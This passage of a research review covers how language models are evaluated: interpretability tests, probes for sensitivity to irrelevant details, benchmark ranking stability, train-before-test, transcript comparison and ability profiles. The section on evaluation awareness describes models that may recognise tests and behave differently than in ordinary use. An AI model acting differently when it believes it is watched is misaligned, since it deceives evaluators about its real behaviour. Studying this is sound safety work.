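A model passes on a pair if it satisfies three rules:

1. The size of Δ is at least 0.4, so the schema affects the model's preference.
2. Copying the original activations for the altered word into a single layer undoes at least 90% of the change.
3. That layer is also the one that works most often across all the pairs, which suggests that the model uses the same mechanism each time.

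Suppose the preference is 3.0 with the original schema and 1.0 with the altered one. Then Δ is 2.0, so the model satisfies the first rule. If restoring the activations in layer 1 raises the preference to 2.9, it undoes 95% of the drop, so the model also satisfies the second rule.

The model trained with schemas passed on 76% of the pairs, and the one trained without them passed on 59%. Habibi and colleagues conclude that their test reveals a failure that accuracy does not show, but the experiment supports a weaker conclusion. The model trained without schemas still passed on most pairs. The two models looked alike only in their accuracy on names, and the shares of whole queries they got right under their own training conditions (72.1% and 94.0%) differed by more than their scores on the new test.

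The rules are also easier to pass than they seem. The first counts a change in either direction, so a model can pass even if its preference moves the wrong way. It also uses only the model's output scores, which makes it a behavioural test with an edited prompt. For the second rule, the two prompts differ only in the altered word, so restoring that word's activations in an early layer nearly undoes the edit. Any model that responds to the word could pass this way, and in the model trained with schemas, 89% of the passes involved the first three layers. The published pass rates combine all three rules, so they don't show how much looking inside the model added.

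The general idea is still useful for tasks with one clearly correct method, such as looking up a name. Habibi and colleagues do not recommend it for open-ended tasks, where several methods may be equally good.

### Predicting sensitivity to irrelevant details

Evaluators may also want to know in advance which correct answers depend on something irrelevant. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, tested this on physics problems. One problem was to calculate the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, and its text also gave the area of the laboratory floor. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules when the area was 10, 20, 40 and 80 m², but the probability it assigned to that answer was almost two-thirds lower at 80 m² than at 10 m².

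The researchers wrote 155 such problems, each in four versions, and used algebra software to prove that the changed detail could not affect the answer. They measured sensitivity as the largest drop in log-probability from the first version to any of the others:

S = max over versions j of [ln P(correct answer | version 1) − ln P(correct answer | version j)]

A problem counted as sensitive if S was at least 0.5, which means the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of at least 1.65. Of 140 problems, 50% were sensitive for Qwen and 23% for Llama 3.1 8B. The largest effects came from irrelevant numbers close to the answer. In a problem whose answer was 6.928 newton-metres, mentioning an unrelated torque of 6.9 cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of more than 20,000.

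Mishra and colleagues then trained a probe on Qwen's pre-answer activations to predict whether a problem was sensitive. They compared it with predictors that don't need activations. The scores in the table are AUROC values, the chance that a predictor ranks a random sensitive problem above a random stable one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on activations, averaged over the four versions | 0.760 |
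| Probe on activations, one version | 0.747 |
| Uncertainty in the model's next-token probabilities | 0.727 |
| Comparison of the outputs for two versions | 0.668 |
| Words in the problem | 0.651 |
| The model's written chain of thought | 0.599 |
| A language model as judge | 0.480 |

The probe did much better than the written reasoning, but its lead over the simple measure of uncertainty was too small to be statistically reliable (95% interval for the difference, −0.074 to +0.141). A separate probe, trained only to predict whether the model would answer correctly, scored 0.766 on the main probe's task, so the main probe may largely be detecting difficulty. It also may not work in other areas of physics, since the researchers could not distinguish its result from chance when they tested it on an area left out of its training.

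An intervention gave clearer results in Qwen. Switching off four attention heads in layer 16 removed the sensitivity on 20 strongly affected problems, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Accuracy on other problems stayed about the same. The same procedure had no reliable effect in Llama or in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

A model may solve a sensitive problem without using a shortcut. Qwen may calculate the energy properly and still become less confident when another number is nearby. Mishra and colleagues also treat whether the model used the detail in its reasoning as a separate question.

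### Standards for interpretation as evaluation

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that findings about a model's internals can count as evaluation only if they meet three standards:

- **Falsifiable:** an experiment could prove the claim wrong.
- **Reproducible:** the method finds the same mechanism in repeated runs and on other kinds of input.
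- **Predictive:** the claim says how the model will behave in situations that nobody has tested yet.

They give three kinds of evidence that current methods are often inadequate. Much of it concerns sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features like those in Anthropic's study.

Features can change meaning with the data. In a 2024 experiment, Kissane and colleagues found a feature for refusing requests in activations from chat conversations, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. Using that feature to check for refusals outside chat would give misleading results.

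Interventions can also have inconsistent effects. Strengthening a feature may change the model's behaviour as expected on one prompt, do nothing on a similar prompt and have side effects on a third. Averaging the effects over many prompts can hide this inconsistency, as an average benchmark score can.

Several explanations may fit the same behaviour. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and chooses the masculine form. One neuron seems to control this choice. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could stand for either "doctor" or "male". The model is inferring gender from profession, which is a bias, only if the neuron stands for "doctor". Only sentences that separate the two, such as one about a male nurse, can show which it stands for, so the internal evidence still depends on a good choice of test questions.

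Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Models built around concepts that experts have labelled | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they leave out the method of copying activations between prompts. The month experiment does fairly well by the same standards. It could have failed, because the swap might have produced a month instead of 14, and it gave similar results for months, weekdays and hours. But it covers only one small model, so we don't know whether others work the same way.

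Some uses may not require all three standards. If a probe reliably predicted which answers would fail on new kinds of questions, it would be useful even if nobody knew what it detected. The standards matter most when an evaluator claims to know the cause of an answer, for example that a model reasons instead of recalling.

### When a model recognises a test

Internal evidence would be especially valuable if models recognise tests, because they might then behave differently from how they do in ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to tell test conversations from real ones. The best model had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. But tests usually have a different format from ordinary use, such as lettered options, so a model may be responding only to the format. When the prompts combined both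 formats with both purposes, the best score fell to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, about chance. Format can also confound probes. Devbunova (2026), cited by Nayan and colleagues, found that probes trained to separate benchmark questions from chat mainly detected format, and that a signal for purpose emerged only when the training examples varied format and purpose independently.

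## Which evaluations predict performance on new tasks

A company choosing a model needs to predict how well it will do on work that no benchmark contains. The company can base that prediction on past scores or on evidence about how the model reached its answers. To compare the two approaches fairly, researchers would collect both kinds of evidence for the same models, make predictions from each and check them against later results. Few studies do anything close to this, so most of the evidence concerns one approach at a time.

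### Rankings that outlast scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, author of a new book on benchmarks, thinks they are broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay on the book's argument, Hardt accepts the usual complaints, including that models exploit flaws in the data and that results often don't carry over to real use. He defends benchmarks because models' rankings often carry over from one dataset to another, even though their scores don't.

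Suppose model A scores 90% on an old test and model B scores 85%, and on a new test they score 74% and 68%. The old scores overestimate how accurate both models will be on the new test, but they correctly predict that A will do better than B.

The best evidence comes from image recognition. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot*, a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different from it as possible. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years from scratch on the new data, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

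*TabBioMed* (2026) found similar stability in models that make predictions from tables of data. It compared the rankings of 13 models on a general benchmark and a biomedical one, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The result was 0.769. Thirteen models form 78 pairs, so the two benchmarks ranked 69 pairs in the same order and nine in the opposite order. The same five models were at the top of both.

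*RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well language models forecast the effects of changes in a company, and compares 12 models' ranking on the benchmark with their ranking on real changes. In 89% of pairs, the model that ranked higher on the benchmark was also the better forecaster of real changes. Ranking the models by price identified the better forecaster in 67% of pairs, and LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two responses, did so in 60% of the pairs it covered. Claude Sonnet ranked second on the benchmark but fifth on real changes, partly because the models in the middle had almost equal scores. The rank correlation was 0.92, but the estimate is rough because there were only 12 models, and its 95% interval went down to 0.50.

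Ranking models doesn't require a huge test. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) drew random halves of an 899-question benchmark and reranked its top ten models on each one. In preliminary results, the leader stayed first in 94% of the draws, and the average rank correlation (τ) between the new and full rankings was 0.89. Some agreement is inevitable because each half is part of the full test. Gaps of less than about two points were too small to show which model was better.

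Fixed answers keep such tests cheap because anyone can score a model with the same key without paying a grader. Two laboratories using the same settings should also get nearly the same score. The key itself can be fairly cheap to make. When labellers are unreliable, the best policy for comparing models is to collect one label per question, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. With 3,000 labels, that means using 3,000 questions rather than labelling 1,000 questions three times each. This works when the labelling mistakes are random, because they lower every model's score in much the same way. It is less safe if some models have memorised the wrong answers.

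### Unequal preparation

The image models in the ImageNot experiment all trained on the same data. Language models train on different data, most of it secret, and Hardt argues that this is one reason their rankings are less stable. A weaker model can beat a stronger one on a test because it trained on more data relevant to that test.

A developer can prepare a model for MMLU without using its questions, for example by training the model on thousands of other multiple-choice exams. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They do not regard it as cheating, but it can make one family of models look better than another. To correct for this, they gave every model the same extra training on similar questions before the test. Most of the sudden jumps in ability that researchers had reported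 in larger models then disappeared.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied this remedy to 61 open models and 24 benchmarks, including HellaSwag. They trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 in all, and then compared the rankings:

| | Models as released | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Average τ between two benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
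| Average τ between two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Average τ between NQ-Open (factual questions) and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Variation in scores that a single factor explains | 70% | 86% |

A τ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks order about 76% of model pairs the same way, and 0.76 means about 88%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

Equal training could also make the rankings agree for the wrong reason. A model trained on HellaSwag can learn to recognise the correct endings without seeing the scenes, as Chandak and colleagues showed, so the new ranking may partly reflect how quickly models learn shortcuts. One result counts against this explanation. The researchers measured how well the models predicted ordinary text from 2025, which was too recent to be in their training data. Among models not trained to follow instructions, the ranking on this text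 before any extra training agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it (τ = 0.78).

The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Almost any test will rank the largest of these above the smallest, so rankings from different tests probably agree less for closely matched leading models.

Many commercial models can't be given equal training because their developers restrict outside training, and many benchmarks no longer come with training questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) adapts each model during the test itself, which requires no training questions and made rankings on related benchmarks agree more closely. Both methods measure what a model can achieve after adaptation, so the ordinary score is more useful to someone who will use a model as released.

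### Combined rankings and close contests

Rankings can also become unstable when a leaderboard combines many tasks. Hardt compares this to an election in which each task votes on the order of the models. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average place on three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two models:** A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
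| **Four models:** A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

Adding C and D puts B ahead of A, although neither C nor D is close to first place and the results for A and B haven't changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the leaders in this way. Averaging accuracies instead of ranks avoids this problem, but the result still depends on the mix of tasks. A combined ranking is more sensitive to such irrelevant changes when the tasks are more varied.

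*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked models by how safely they responded under different benchmarks and scoring methods. One Gemma 2 model stayed within three places at the safe end of the ranking, whichever benchmark and scoring method were used. The models whose ranks were unstable were mostly in the middle, and one built for financial work moved across nine places. A buyer can therefore rely on such a ranking to avoid a very unsafe model, but not to choose between two similar ones.

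### Predicting ability from correct solutions

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests directly whether evidence about method adds anything to accuracy. On a saturated benchmark, models with the same score can still differ in their transcripts, the full records of their work, including their reasoning and any use of software tools. The researchers simulated saturation with past models:

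1. They grouped models by the half-year of their release. To predict the ability of one group, they used seven or eight models from the previous half-year as references. The main results cover 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026.
2. They collected benchmark questions in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. A question counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all answered it correctly. The rest formed a harder set.
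3. They measured each model's ability on the harder set with item response theory. This was the number to predict.
4. They drew up to 100 saturated questions in each field and kept only the transcripts that ended in a correct answer.
5. A judge, itself one of the three strongest reference models, read two correct transcripts for the same question and chose the one from the more capable model. It judged each pair in both orders.
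6. Comparisons between reference models, whose abilities the researchers already knew, showed how strongly the judge's choices tracked real differences.

If the judge prefers a new model to a reference model in w of n comparisons, the estimate of the new model's ability is

θ_new = θ_reference + (1/k) × ln[(w + 1) / (n − w + 1)]

where k is the judge's sensitivity to differences in ability. Suppose the reference model has an ability of 0.5 and k is 1.1. If the judge prefers the new model in 74 of 98 comparisons, the logarithm is ln(75/25), or about 1.1, and the new model's estimated ability is 1.5. The final estimate combines such results across reference models and benchmarks.

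The table gives the average squared error of the predictions. The baseline uses no transcripts and gives every new model the average ability of the reference models.

| Field | Baseline | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

Overall, pairwise comparison cut the typical error from about 1.2 to 0.5 units of ability, a 5.3-fold reduction in squared error. The weak and strong models in the study's worked example are 1.7 units apart. By the study's main statistical test, which also penalises unstable predictions, the improvement was reliable only in coding and cybersecurity.

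Simpler ways of using the transcripts did much worse. The researchers had a judge rate each transcript from 1 to 10, converted the text into numerical representations, and counted features such as length and expressions of doubt. These methods had errors between 0.86 and 1.01, so length or style alone doesn't account for the success of pairwise comparison.

### How much the transcripts add

The baseline, a forecast that new models will equal the average of the previous half-year's models, is easy to beat. New models are usually better than their predecessors, so this forecast is almost certain to be too low. A forecast that continued the recent trend would be harder to beat.

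Some weaker models still got some of the saturated questions wrong, so ordinary accuracy contained information that the baseline ignored. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only questions that every reference and target model in the period had solved, the squared error was 49% of the baseline's, so it fell by a factor of about two instead of 5.3. In coding it was still only 19%, but in science it was 118%, so the transcripts no longer helped there.

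The gain may be smaller partly because the stricter rule also removes the questions on which strong and weak solutions differ most and changes the ability to predict. The evidence is strongest in coding and cybersecurity, where models take many steps and can solve the same task in very different ways.

To find out which parts of the transcripts mattered, the researchers removed one kind of content at a time and repeated the predictions on a smaller set of questions. The numbers are squared errors:

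| | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete transcript | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Without reasoning | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Without tool use | none used | none used | 0.17 | 0.79 |

Removing the reasoning hurt the predictions in every field, though in mathematics the change could be due to chance. Tool use mattered in cybersecurity but not in coding, although it made up about half of the transcripts in both. Removing the model's ordinary messages made no significant difference in any field.

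The useful information was also spread through the transcripts. In mathematics and coding, the judge did not need any particular third of the text, but in cybersecurity, removing the last third raised the error by 0.43.

Commercial developers often hide their models' reasoning, so the researchers tested six commercial models on coding with all reasoning removed. Pairwise comparison beat the baseline for all six, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

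### When the judge misreads a new kind of model

The method failed on the first reasoning models. For early 2025, it used judges and reference models from late 2024, before open reasoning models were available. In mathematics, the average squared error was 0.24 for the three ordinary models and 6.20 for the five reasoning models, which the judges underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error only to 3.37, so the text's unfamiliar style was at most part of the problem.

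Pairwise comparison failed to beat the baseline in four of ten predictions in mathematics and science, going back to early 2024. Old reference models also cause error. When the researchers predicted the science ability of early 2026 models, the squared error was 0.25 with reference models from the previous half-year and 10.39 with reference models from 2023.

A physics question about the possible energies of a simple quantum system shows what the judge responds to. Both models chose the correct option. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b stated a standard result from memory, while GLM-5.2, a much stronger model on the harder questions, derived it. The judge preferred GLM-5.2's answer in both orders of presentation, but missed a false statement in its derivation, that the squares of +1 and −1 add up to 1.

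The judge picked the stronger model without checking that its method was sound. The judge's choice can still predict performance on new tasks, since models that write out derivations may well tend to be more capable. It would no longer do so if developers trained weak models to write in the same way.

### Ability profiles

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) predicts success from the demands of each question instead of from transcripts. It uses 18 scales, which cover abilities such as reasoning and attention, as well as knowledge of different fields. A language model reads the description of each level on a scale and rates how much of that ability or knowledge a question requires, with 0 meaning none.

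The researchers rated about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks and collected the answers of 15 models. They profiled each model by measuring how its success rate falls as the demand on each scale rises. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success. They also trained a program to predict from a question's 18 ratings whether a given model will answer it correctly.

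Suppose a model has an ability of 3.5 in quantitative reasoning and 2 in legal knowledge. MMLU's question about daps might need level 2 in reasoning and no legal knowledge, so the model should get it right. A question about inheritance tax might need level 2 in reasoning and level 4 in legal knowledge, so the model will probably fail. A forecast based on the model's average score would be the same for both questions.

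About 88% of the predictions were right for leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o. That figure is hard to judge without a baseline, because a forecaster who always predicts success will be right 80% of the time for a model that answers 80% of questions correctly. The more useful result is that the method did better than predictors that worked from the text of the questions, especially on new tasks and new benchmarks.

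A profile still summarises right and wrong answers, so it shows which demands a model can meet but not whether the model met them in the intended way. If a model has memorised the answers to difficult law questions, its profile will show strong legal knowledge, and the forecast for new law questions will be too high.

### Scientific reasoning and forecasting

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested whether success on one kind of question carries over to another kind about the same subject. They turned 4,760 real scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions. Some asked which of four technical approaches would make an advance possible, and others asked whether a described advance would happen by a certain date. These are the results for advances after each model's training data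 ended:

| Model | Choosing the approach | Whether it will happen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.2% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58.9% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 51.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 46.6% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4% | 45.3% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% |

GPT-5.4 beat GPT-OSS-20B by 33 points at choosing the approach but trailed it by 3.5 points at predicting whether the advance would happen. Always answering "no" to the prediction questions would have scored 57%, better than any of the models. Even the models' ranking didn't transfer between the two tasks, which limits Hardt's argument to tasks that depend on similar abilities.

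However, the low scores may not show a weakness specific to predicting the future. GPT-5.4 scored only 50.3% on whether an advance would happen, even when the advance came before its training data ended. Some of the questions describe a real finding with a detail changed, so a model has to know or guess the exact result. A scientist with good judgement about where a field is heading might also find that difficult.

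In the same study, more detailed proposals were a poor sign that a model could tell which approach would succeed. The researchers asked models to propose their own approach to each problem and had a language model score the proposals from 0 to 10. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the score for specific detail rose from 2.9 to 6.2, while the score for matching the approach that scientists actually used rose only from 2.2 to 3.3.

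### Costs, access and decisions

These evaluations differ greatly in what they require:

| Evaluation | Access needed | Main cost | Decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a fixed key | Answers | One run per question | Which models to shortlist |
| Accuracy after equal training | Permission to train the model, and training questions | A training run for each model and benchmark | Which model to adapt |
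| Repeated or edited questions | Answers | Several runs, and new keys for some edits | Whether a model is dependable on a task |
| Ability profile | Answers to rated questions | Rating each question once | Which tasks to give a model |
| Comparison of correct transcripts | Transcripts, preferably with reasoning, and recent reference models | About $55 to $105 for each half-year's models | Whether a new model is stronger than a saturated score shows |
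| Checking solutions | Written solutions | Expert time, or less reliable model judges | Whether the written reasoning supports an answer |
| Examining internals | The model's parameters | Researchers' time, sometimes hours per prompt | What caused a particular failure |

Comparing transcripts can cost much less. In coding and cybersecurity, using a tenth of the questions cost about $6 and was enough to beat the baseline. The larger obstacle is that the comparison requires existing results for the reference models on harder questions.

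A private test on the buyer's own tasks is usually the cheapest useful step in choosing a model after consulting a public ranking. A law firm could collect 200 past questions with known answers and run each shortlisted model on them several times. This would measure accuracy on the firm's own work, and the repeated runs would show how consistent the answers are. Evidence about how a model reaches its answers becomes worth paying for when the firm can't test the cases that worry it most, such as rare questions in which the usual rule doesn't apply.

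Deciding whether a model is safe to deploy requires more than a ranking, because the safest of several models may still not be safe enough. If one model refuses 97% of dangerous requests and another refuses 99%, the second is better, but it still complies with 10,000 of every million dangerous requests. An evaluator has to estimate the failure rate under realistic conditions, but Hardt's own evidence suggests that absolute rates carry over poorly from one dataset to another.

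The direction of an error matters too. A buyer who underestimates a model may miss a good product, but a safety evaluator who does so may approve a model with dangerous abilities that nobody has prepared for. The judges of early 2025 underestimated models in mathematics just after models had improved sharply. Hardt's group also points out that model judges favour their own answers. When a new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction reduces the number of human-checked answers an evaluation needs by at most half.
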